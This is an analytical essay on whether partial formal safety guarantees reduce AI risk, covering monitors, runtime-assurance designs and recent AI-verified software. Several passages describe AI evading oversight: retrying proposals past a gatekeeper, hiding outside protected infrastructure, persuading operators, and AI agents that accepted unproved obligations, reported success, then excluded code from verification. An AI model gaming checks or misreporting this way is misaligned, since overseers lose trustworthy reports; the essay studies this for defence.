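Tegmark and Omohundro quote a lock-picker's remark that "security is only as good as its weakest link". Whether this applies here depends on the attackers as well as the defence.

Suppose ten routes lead to the same catastrophe, and engineers close nine of them completely. The table gives illustrative numbers for an attacker's chance of success before and after, under different assumptions.

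| Attacker | All ten routes open | Nine routes closed |
|---|---|---|
| Can use every route and knows which is open | 100% | 100% |
| Varies in skill, and the hardest route stays open | 100% | 10% |
| Varies in skill, and the easiest route stays open | 100% | 100% |
| Can try three routes and does not know which is open | 100% | 30% |
| Can use every route but faces ten monitors | 80% | 11% |

The premise is true of the attacker in the first row. The next two rows assume ten equally common levels of skill and ten routes of increasing difficulty, so that only the most skilled tenth of attackers can use the hardest route. Closing the nine easier routes therefore stops 90% of attackers, but closing the nine harder ones stops nobody, because every attacker can use the easiest route. A research programme that starts with the most interesting problems could easily close the harder routes and leave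 the easiest one open.

Even the good result in the second row is fragile. If there are a thousand attackers, a hundred of them can still succeed, and one success may be enough. Skill also spreads. Omohundro wrote in 2024 that the experts needed for sophisticated cyberattacks were "fortunately still rare", but he expected AI to make their abilities available to teenage hackers. If everyone can download an expert attacker, the result in the second row becomes the same as in the first.

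The fourth row depends on how many routes the attacker can try. An attacker who can try only three, picked at random, finds the open one 30% of the time. Cheap AI labour could let the attacker try all ten, which would bring the figure back to 100%. Published proofs also make the search easier, because the attacker can see which routes to skip. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that anyone can check, so their programme would have this side effect until the last route was closed.

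In the last row, defenders have ten monitors, each with a 20% chance of catching an attack on the route it watches. With one monitor on each route, an attack gets through 80% of the time. If the defenders move all ten to the only open route, and the monitors fail independently, an attack gets through with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. One of the best arguments for incomplete protection is that it lets defenders concentrate their monitoring on the routes that proofs don't cover.

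But catching an attempt must also stop the attacker from trying again. Someone who can try ten times without consequences has about a 68% chance of getting past the monitors at least once. Omohundro points out that fines and prison deter people, but that someone who can release AI agents anonymously has much less to fear when defenders catch one.

The ten-route example also assumes that each route has a single obstacle, while a real attack usually has several steps. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA, and spreads it with drones. They would put a guarantee at every stage, including the chips that run the AI. But the group needs every stage to work, so a guarantee at any one of them would stop this plan. Defenders therefore need only one reliable obstacle on each route, and securing a component that many routes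 share can close them all. If nine of the ten routes need a DNA synthesiser, a gatekeeper on every synthesiser closes all nine, although one old machine without a gatekeeper would reopen them.

Some routes may avoid the protected components. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, described one in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012). An AI could leave a person's defenses intact and persuade them to give up their goals with a convincing but wrong argument. Dai concluded that security in general cannot be defined without reference to people's goals and is therefore about as hard to achieve as AI that shares those goals. Omohundro has also acknowledged that an AI hiding itself and gathering resources outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem, and that the years before such infrastructure is universal would be the most dangerous. Proofs about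 components don't close these routes, so the premise is most convincing when applied to an AI that can use them.

### Developers who deploy without guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro give two examples of how little a careful developer controls. Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, and within a week somebody leaked its weights, the numbers that define the model. An anonymous hacker altered another open model to create "Chaos-GPT", with the goal of destroying humanity.

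Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, gives an economic reason to expect more of this. In the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that explicit, verifiable software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at, so some developers will keep using systems that nobody can verify. Restricting AI to being a tool would not last either, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action would be best and having it write the answer as commands for a robot.

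This is a good reason to doubt that guarantees on AI systems will protect anyone from the systems that lack them, but it is a much weaker objection to guarantees on the things an AI might attack. A verified login mechanism resists a leaked model just as it resists a carefully controlled one, and the owner of a power station can install it without any AI company's agreement. Omohundro says the work focuses on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks.

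Finishing the research would not solve the problem of unguaranteed AI either, because a complete method for building provably safe AI restrains only the developers who use it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards under which powerful hardware would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the safety rules. McCluskey put the chance that the strategy would significantly reduce AI risk at about 50% if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how that coordination would come about. Control through hardware also gets harder as capable models shrink, and by early 2025 Omohundro acknowledged that models small enough to run on a phone might be able to do harm. The premise about unguaranteed AI is mainly about adoption, and it weakens the case for the full programme as well as for its early results.

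### "The only path" and the easier problems

Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable general AI seems to leave no room for partial results. In *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a talk, Tegmark said that against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough" and that harm has to be impossible. Yet their paper also lists easier problems to solve before anyone attempts a specification such as "don't drive humanity extinct":

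- preventing access to a computer without valid credentials
- securing blockchains against large-scale theft
- protecting private communications
- securing critical infrastructure, including the way its systems work together.

They expect "immediate improvements in AI safety" from this work. On infrastructure, they mention that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

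The two positions are compatible because guaranteeing safety is different from reducing risk. In their abstract, Tegmark and Omohundro say that theirs is the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AI. A guarantee against every attack has to be complete, more or less by definition. Their list is about reducing risk, and work that falls short of a guarantee can do that. They even call today's training methods valuable, though inadequate against adversaries. In one place they go further and describe their approach as likely the only way to avoid existential risk. That claim does need the premises about adversaries and open routes, and it is much harder to defend. But it is still a claim about what is enough for safety, and it does not imply that the first steps are useless.

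Tegmark's later work fits this reading. In a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, he described an attempt to build a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. A verified Signal would be useful even if nobody ever proved anything about a superintelligence.

In August 2024, Wei Dai commented on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), a post by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, and asked whether anyone could formalise social systems and their desirable properties, given how little people understand about human values. In Dai's experience, cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler concepts, and they still published security proofs that contained errors or used the wrong definition of security. Omohundro answered that the immediate need was infrastructure that was provably resistant to attack, and suggested formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets and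 voting rules.

Dai replied that this much lower ambition was more feasible but would not address dangers such as AI-created bioweapons. Dai also could not see how it was an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro said that the low ambition was only for the first stage, and that the later stages were impossible without that one. For example, people could not fully trust an agreement enforced by software until the software ran on provably secure hardware. Omohundro would have welcomed a pause but thought it could bring only a short delay, which people should use to develop provable safety.

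Omohundro's reply explains why the first stage is necessary, but it does not show that the stage has any value of its own. If secure hardware matters only because later guarantees depend on it, the benefit still comes at the end, and a short window makes the first stage worthless. Goldhaber and Omohundro give a better answer in the post itself, where they write that every extension of the "formally safe zone" would make an AI takeover more difficult. That benefit would be incremental, though they do not estimate its size. Dai's example of bioweapons is a fair test of this claim. Verified voting software would do nothing about bioweapons, while gatekeepers on DNA synthesisers might help a good deal.

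Hatfield-Dodds has made a related complaint about how advocates present the field. They cite closed, well-understood domains as evidence that guarantees are feasible, but explain why guarantees are important by pointing to current and near-future AI in general, which operates in open domains. Hatfield-Dodds concedes that the two arguments often come from different people. Even so, combining them doesn't show that guarantees are feasible for the AI systems said to need them.

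*Provably safe systems* is open to this criticism because it argues for urgency from the risk of human extinction, but its clearest specification is about logins. The criticism is weaker when a closed problem is part of an open one. Protecting a powerful model's weights from theft is a fairly well-defined security task, and a theft could let people remove the model's safeguards. Hatfield-Dodds at first said that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda", and later added that it could be part of one.

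### One imperfect layer among several

Much of the argument no longer applies if nobody expects proofs to ensure safety on their own. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety, and that it will take "defense in depth", with work both before and after deployment. This is often called the Swiss cheese approach, because each layer of protection has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Hatfield-Dodds supports such a portfolio and wants formal verification in it, but objects to exaggerated claims about what verification can do.

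Omohundro accepts the approach for now. Engineers will probably have to combine proved components in unproved ways for a while. Omohundro considers this better than current practice, though every unproved part remains a possible vulnerability. One researcher in the field describes provable safety as providing some of the layers of protection, and admits that this makes "guaranteed" a misleading name for it.

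An intelligent attacker can search for a path through the holes in all the layers of defence, but proofs are still a useful addition because they tend to fail for different reasons from the other layers. If a proof rests on a mistaken specification or a faulty chip, for example, a monitor that watches the system in use might notice the resulting misbehaviour. On this view, a partial guarantee can be valuable even if it would not stop a superintelligence by itself.

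Yudkowsky and Soares do not think humanity should wait for proof that a superintelligence will be good, yet they have little hope for partial measures. They write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They object to building superintelligence because they think researchers are nowhere near able to make it friendly, so disaster is the default outcome rather than a small remaining risk. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, which needs to stop, rather than a car with faulty seatbelts. If they are right, a verified power grid would be like a better seatbelt, though it could still save lives in the lesser accidents that weaker AI might cause before then.

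## What a partial guarantee does and does not rule out

A guarantee can be partial because it covers only a weak property or a short period, or because it only bounds a probability. It can also be partial because the model is so conservative that it overstates the danger, or because the proof depends on assumptions that somebody else has to make true.

A typical weak property in software is the absence of run-time errors. A program with this guarantee never reads outside its own memory, overflows a number or uses a variable before setting it. That removes many of the faults that attackers use to take control of a program, but the program can still compute the wrong answer. Some weak properties sound like full correctness. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that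 compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, but that theorem alone does not rule out a program that leaves every file unchanged.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guaranteeing an AI's safety for only a short period. The AI runs for a fixed time, then stops or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another stretch. A shorter stretch is easier to verify because fewer things can happen in it. But a five-minute guarantee for a power grid does not cover the sixth minute. The AI could keep every line within its limits for five minutes by draining the reserves, leaving no safe schedule for the minutes that follow.

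A low chance of error on each test does not guarantee a low chance of error over many tests. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that tests each proposal separately and has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe one. If the AI keeps making new proposals after each rejection, all of them are unsafe, and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% over ten proposals and 92% over fifty. The AI needs no bad intent for this, since many planners normally work by retrying. The gatekeeper can avoid the problem by working out the whole set of permitted actions before it sees any proposal, with at most a 5% chance that the set contains an unsafe one. The AI can then retry without raising the risk of that decision. Risks from separate decisions still add up, as the risk of a modelling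 error does in the power-grid example.

A cautious model errs in the other direction, so the main remaining risk is that the system does too little. If a self-driving car's model assumes that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, the car will be very safe in a busy street but may hardly move. Better proofs cannot always fix this. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, but the sensors barely distinguish the two. No set of readings is more than 10 percentage points more likely in one situation than in the other. If a gatekeeper may approve the action at most 5% of the time when it is unsafe, it can approve it at most 15% of the time when it is safe. This is a special case of a limit that Wan and colleagues prove for every possible gatekeeper, and only better information can raise the 15%.

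Finally, a guarantee holds only under its assumptions. The lean-zip theorem covers only files smaller than a gigabyte. It also depends on everything in the trusted base, including Lean, the proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug, since patched. Such bugs are alarming but rare, and the newsletter Computer Things ranks them as far less common than the other ways verified code goes wrong.

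### Running an AI only while a backup could still recover

A guarantee over a short period can support operation without a time limit, provided that every period ends in a safe state. The Simplex architecture, which engineers have used since the 1990s, is based on this idea. An advanced controller, which may be an unverified neural network, runs the system as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring it to safety. Otherwise, a decision module switches to the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup does not have to do the advanced controller's job. In a self-driving car, for example, the backup has to be able to stop the car but not to navigate across town.

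The decision module has to act before the system is in danger, because cars and aircraft have momentum. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that point on. The module hands control to the backup while the system is still in a recoverable state, with a margin for how far the system could move before the next check.

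In the original design, engineers verify the backup in advance, which is hard for most realistic machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with a second school, which checks the backup's planned path while the system runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, give a version of the second kind. It repeats four steps:

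1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The decision module runs the plan through a model of the system and checks that every state along the way is safe, including the last.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

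Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a fallen tree 110 metres ahead. Its backup plan is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 40 metres. Every second, the advanced controller proposes holding the car's speed for another second. The first proposal would leave the car 90 metres from the tree, so the module accepts it. The second would leave 70 metres and the third 50, so the module accepts those too. The fourth would leave only 30 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the module rejects it and brakes, and the car stops 10 metres from the tree.

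Each check covers one command from the advanced controller and the backup's short plan, which ends in a state where the system can stay safe. If the system starts with a safe plan stored, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, then by induction there is a safe plan at every step. Nobody had to prove anything about what the advanced controller would do over the whole journey. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' examples, a group of robots crossing a circle, the plans lasted about 12 steps, or less than four seconds. Checking one with allowance for outside disturbances took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

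A faulty backup does not break this guarantee. If the car's backup produces a plan to swerve into oncoming traffic, that plan fails the check and the module uses the braking plan from the previous second. If the backup never produces an acceptable plan, the system is useless, but the car still stops safely.

A faulty world model does break the guarantee. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop. The module still lets it come within 50 metres, so the car passes every check and hits the tree at 10 metres per second. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can also fail along with the planner if they share a corrupted camera feed or map. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and hand over to the backup if any appear. On the wet road, the first sign might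 come only when the car brakes, too late to avoid the tree.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Adding a decision module set to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart raised the closest approach to 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the full design kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. These results are good evidence that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system, but they don't show how it handles modelling errors, because the module made its predictions with the same aircraft model that the simulation used.

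The design also reduces performance. The advanced controller may have been about to steer round the tree, which could have been safe, but the module checked only whether the car could brake. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, calls this an underappreciated problem that all three share. A more capable backup would interfere less, but it would take more work to build and its plans might take longer to check.

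For powerful AI, the main limitation is that some actions leave no recoverable state. A car can pull over and a grid can return to a conventional schedule, but no backup controller can take back working instructions for a weapon after a chatbot has given them to someone. Wan and colleagues' guarantee also requires that the AI have no other channel through which to act, and this condition fails if the AI persuades an operator to do something on its behalf.

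### What 49,280 proofs left out

AI agents can now write software together with its proofs, and one collection of such software shows in detail what the proofs miss. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software in the programming language SPARK, nearly all written by AI agents. SPARK's verification tool breaks verification into proof obligations, small statements such as "this index never runs past the end of the array". The agents wrote tests, specifications, code and hints for the tool, then repaired whatever it could not prove. A human supervisor chose between the agents' options and gave strategic advice, but wrote none of their code or proofs. The tool proved all 49,280 obligations.

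| Software | What the proofs establish | Main other check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Correct results, relative to a mathematical model | Official test cases |
| Post-quantum cryptography (meant to withstand quantum computers) | No run-time errors | Official test cases |
| Programs for SSH, VPN and secure-messaging connections | No run-time errors | Mostly exchanges with independent programs |
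| Certificate authority | Correct reading of incoming data; otherwise no run-time errors | Unit tests |
| Hash map, a data structure that a person wrote | Correct results | Unit tests |

The total number of obligations is a poor measure of how much the proofs rule out. About 70% of the obligations belong to the cryptographic library, and another 10% to the hash map, which has only 1,800 lines. The SSH, VPN and messaging programs make up a third of the code but have 14% of the obligations. Nobody proved that these programs follow their protocols or that the protocols are secure.

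The proofs did not catch two defects. One was in the program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both ends of a connection derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. Every proof obligation still passed. The opening handshake also worked, because it did not use the derived keys. The first encrypted packet failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would probably have communicated without error, because both would have swapped the same values.

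The other defect was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. FrodoKEM packs a message into a list of numbers, and the number of bits in each depends on the security level. The agent's encoder always used two bits, which is right only for the smallest parameter set. It met every proof obligation and passed the official tests for that set, but failed the tests for the larger ones.

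Philipp treats the encoder as an example of a correct proof of a wrong specification. Such mistakes also occur in software built by specialist teams. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in a company's verified cryptographic libraries, four of them in the specifications and proofs. A proof checker cannot detect a wrong specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. Philipp proposes that people check each specification against the published standard, which could become a bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

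The agents also got round weak checks. SPARK lets a programmer tell the tool to accept a statement without proof, which is useful for finishing a draft. When an agent could not prove some obligations for ML-KEM, another post-quantum method, it used this feature to accept them and reported success. A reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agents' instructions. The agents then excluded many pieces of code from verification. Philipp could not ban all such exclusions, because network code has to stay outside the proof, so human review remains the safeguard. A gatekeeper must therefore check which assumptions a proof uses and which code it covers, as well as whether its steps are valid.

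The reported 20- to 40-fold saving in human effort comes from one comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar FrodoKEM implementation with a proof that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agents took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on improving the agents' instructions lowers it to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. It is also little evidence of how much work stronger guarantees would take, since neither version was proved to compute the right result. Even if the estimated saving is several times too high, three of the projects together took only about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees.

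### When guarantees add up

Most of the faults in verified software turn up where the verified code meets something unverified. In lean-zip, 105 million test runs with altered inputs found no memory errors in the agents' code, but they did find a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which has no theorems, and an overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found over more than eight months, in three verified research systems that coordinate several servers. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. They were in the specifications, the verification tools and the thin layers of code connecting the verified parts to the network and the disk.

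Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for closing these gaps. Each component comes with an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it delivers. If component A's guarantee holds whenever its assumption does, and component B guarantees that assumption, then A's guarantee holds for the two together. This avoids having to analyse the combined system from scratch, which can have a trillion states when each component has a million.

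*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to a small rover that must never run out of power. A planner chooses where the rover goes, and a navigation component steers it there. The planner's proof assumes that returning to the last power station takes no more energy than the rover has used since leaving it, which the navigation component guarantees.

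Suppose the battery holds 100 units and the rover uses up to 2 between decisions. After spending 48, it has 52 left and can continue, because after the next move it will have spent at most 50 and have at least 50 left. Then it has to turn back. The journey home uses at most 50, so the rover arrives. The planner's engineers only needed to know that limit on the journey home, not how the navigation system steers.

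Suppose they never wrote the assumption down. The navigation team installs a neural network that tends to choose smooth ground, and its route home needs 60 units. The network still avoids every obstacle, and the planner still turns the rover back exactly when its proof requires. The rover stops 10 units short of the station with an empty battery, although both components meet their written specifications.

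Phan and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Their navigation component has an advanced controller and a backup, and only the backup is guaranteed to stay within the energy limit. So when the planner sends the rover home, it must also switch navigation to the backup at the same moment. If each component switched to its backup independently, the rover could still run out of power.

Something similar went wrong in Chapar, one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied. Chapar keeps copies of data on several servers, and its proofs are meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. Its algorithms are sound if the network is reliable, but its servers used UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice, and no other part of the system corrected for this. In one test, a user stored a placeholder and replaced it with a request, and a second user read the request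 and stored a reply. The network then delivered the placeholder again, and a server wrote it over the request. A third user saw the reply without the request.

Circular assumptions need extra care because, if A and B must each behave well only when the other does, both can misbehave without violating their contracts. The usual solution is to argue one step at a time. Both parts start safe, and each assumes only that the other has been safe up to the previous step. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general rule that also covers systems with continuous physics or incomplete observations. Each part's assumption must follow from the other parts' guarantees and the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings. This ARIA-funded work is a mathematical framework, and practical tools are left for later. Even a perfect composition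 still depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings, such as the amount of friction on the road.

### Whether a guarantee is worth having alone

A partial guarantee is useful on its own if it would still hold, and would make some serious harm less likely, even if all other work on provable safety stopped tomorrow.

Answering the first question requires tracing every assumption to something that already exists. The rover planner's proof fails this test if navigation has no energy guarantee yet, however good the proof is. Engineers might recover part of its value by measuring how much energy return trips use and adding a generous reserve, but the result would rest on testing as well as proof. Outsiders can apply the test only if developers publish the details. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), a response from the company whose libraries Kobeissi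 examined, accepts the need to be precise about what the proofs cover, against which specifications and under which assumptions.

The second question is what remains possible. A proof that a chatbot never prints any phrase on a list of dangerous instructions could hold today, but a user could ask the chatbot to word the same instructions differently. The proof for the SSH program does better, ruling out a class of faults that could let a stranger take over a computer by sending it a malformed message. It depends on a compiler, a processor and some unverified connecting code, all of which exist. The proof ruled out those faults even while the swapped values kept the program from communicating with anyone. How much this protects the computer's owner depends on whether an attacker has another easy way in, such as a stolen password.

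## Verified software for critical infrastructure as an early payoff

Verified components for critical infrastructure are the strongest candidate for an early result that is useful on its own. They run on equipment people already own, and operators can install them without an AI company's agreement. Professional hackers have also attacked some of them in tests.

### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

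DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017 to build vehicle software without the flaws that let hackers take control. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A "red team" of professional hackers attacked the vehicles, and at the start it could easily take over either aircraft.

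The engineers then rebuilt much of the software around seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides what memory each program may use and which programs may communicate. Researchers had proved that seL4 meets its specification and keeps programs apart unless the system's designer connects them. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proofs for its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years.

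Verifying everything on an aircraft was too expensive. The engineers wrote much of the quadcopter's flight software in a language that rules out memory errors, but they did not prove that the aircraft would fly well. On Little Bird, they left an ordinary Linux system in charge of the camera and confined it to a partition, a walled-off part of the computer whose boundary seL4 enforces.

In 2015 the red team had six weeks to try to reach the rest of the Little Bird helicopter's software from the camera's partition, which it already controlled. Most real attackers start from a worse position. Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who set up the programme, reported that the team never got out of the partition or disrupted the helicopter's operation.

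This bears directly on the argument that a capable adversary will find whatever the proofs do not cover. DARPA gave the red team an unverified component to start from, so it did not have to find one. The team gained only the camera, because the proofs covered the barrier around it. That isolation limited the harm from a single bad part, which could otherwise have compromised the whole system.

Much about the helicopter's safety remained unproved. An enemy could still have jammed the radio link or sent false satellite-navigation signals, and a mistake in the flight-control algorithms could have caused a crash without an attack. The seL4 proofs also did not cover timing, so a kernel can fully meet its specification while the processor leaks protected memory to attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown. These attacks, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, read protected memory by measuring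 how long a processor takes over certain operations.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Very little software will ever get 20 person-years of expert attention. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), written with the start-up Theorem, reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are shared code that programs use for common jobs, such as reading XML files or unpacking archives, so a flaw in one can expose thousands of products.

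The project started from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source libraries by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzers improve on purely random testing by tracking which inputs reach new parts of the program, but they still can't try every possible input.

Claude converted the tests into theorems about every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program exits normally on all of these inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

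The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a total of a billion lines. OpenNET's total is more plausible, because 239 programs at 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million.

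The trusted base consists of Rocq, the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and the wording of each theorem. It does not include the compiler, because the proofs are about the machine instructions it produced. seL4's original proof stopped at the C code, and a later project extended it to the compiled program.

Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library, where certain inputs make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. For a few programs the work went beyond crashes, such as a proof by Claude that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to the published standard.

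The guarantees cover less than a reader might assume from the phrase "123 verified libraries." Each library has about two entry points, so a function that the tests never call may have no proof. The proofs also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple family of processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, a more complicated standard library than the one in the proofs. Most users therefore run machine code that the proofs don't cover. A corrected line in libexpat's source code, however, protects people on every kind of processor, so for now the bug fixes may be worth more than the proofs.

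Leip's own project shows that verifying software on x86, the more common platform, is hard but that progress is quick. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began in mid-September 2026 and took about six weeks, until the end of October, to publish a proof covering a complete run of a small x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Even a very simple program runs a lot of glibc code before its own first line. One text-comparison routine has 14 instructions in the RISC-V library and 316 in the version that glibc chose for Zellic's processor. The theorem assumes that exact processor model, a program with a single thread, and no interference from outside the process. It also allows the program to crash while starting up. With these limits, the proof would not yet satisfy a power company.

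A no-crash guarantee also doesn't rule out logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, and changing the processor won't fix that. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a server that accepts an expired password may otherwise run normally. To rule that out, somebody has to write the password rule into the specification.

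### Signal down to the machine code

Google DeepMind did this for the encryption in the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system of AI agents that proved properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, in machine code for ARM processors. The proofs cover the "handshake" in which two devices agree on a secret key, and the method that keeps changing the keys as a conversation continues. They establish four things:

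- Handshake secrecy: an outsider cannot learn the key that the devices agree on.
- Authentication: a message comes from the person it appears to come from.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a temporary theft of keys, the conversation becomes private again.

A program can violate any of these without crashing. Cryptographers had proved similar properties of protocols before, but on paper designs or simplified models. Chaudhuri and colleagues call theirs the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The connection to code matters because programmers can implement a sound protocol incorrectly, as happened with the swapped values in Philipp's SSH program.

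One agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and a team of others searched for proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program at the core of the proof checker, verified it against the specification that people had approved, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier. The resulting proof is about 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. That is three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in any of the trusted lines could undermine the guarantee.

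Accounts differ on the size of the proof. The short description attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines". A German news item from the same day, *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), cites DeepMind for a figure of more than six million, which matches the paper. The lower number is probably left over from an earlier stage of the work. The discrepancy doesn't affect what the theorems guarantee.

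The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. Schock reports DeepMind's view that comparable tasks used to take expert teams years. To check that the theorems could detect real mistakes, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into test copies. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specifications can catch at least some real bugs, though two known bugs are a small sample.

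This guarantee, too, is narrower than the headline suggests. The agents verified a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up two-person conversations and exchanges messages. The proofs don't cover key generation, so they would still hold if a phone produced predictable keys that an eavesdropper could work out and use to read every message.

The proofs also differ in strength. A computational proof limits the chance that an attacker with realistic computing power succeeds, assuming that the cryptographic building blocks are secure. Chaudhuri and colleagues have such proofs against ordinary computers, but only a symbolic proof against a future quantum computer. The symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and it covers only the secrecy of the handshake.

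Human effort now goes mostly into deciding what to prove. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) needed 1,595 agent sessions for one part of the compression library liblzma, and people kept control of all the models and specifications throughout. A proof about the decoder's published source code would not have stopped the back door that an engineer discovered in the same library in 2024. Somebody had spent years gaining the maintainer's trust and had then hidden the back door in the files used to build the library, outside that source code.

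### From verified code to less risk from AI

These results largely settle whether useful proofs can arrive early. Their value against AI risk depends on a longer chain:

1. Proofs remove exploitable flaws from software that people use.
2. Attackers, whether human or AI, then do less damage.
3. The computers that hold powerful AI models become harder to rob, so fewer people get hold of the model weights.
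4. Governments and developers have more time to respond to dangerous AI.

Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* relays Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had identified more than 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them, about 8%, and confirmed 1,726, or 91% of those. A proof that excludes a whole class of flaws would spare people from checking and then repairing each one separately.

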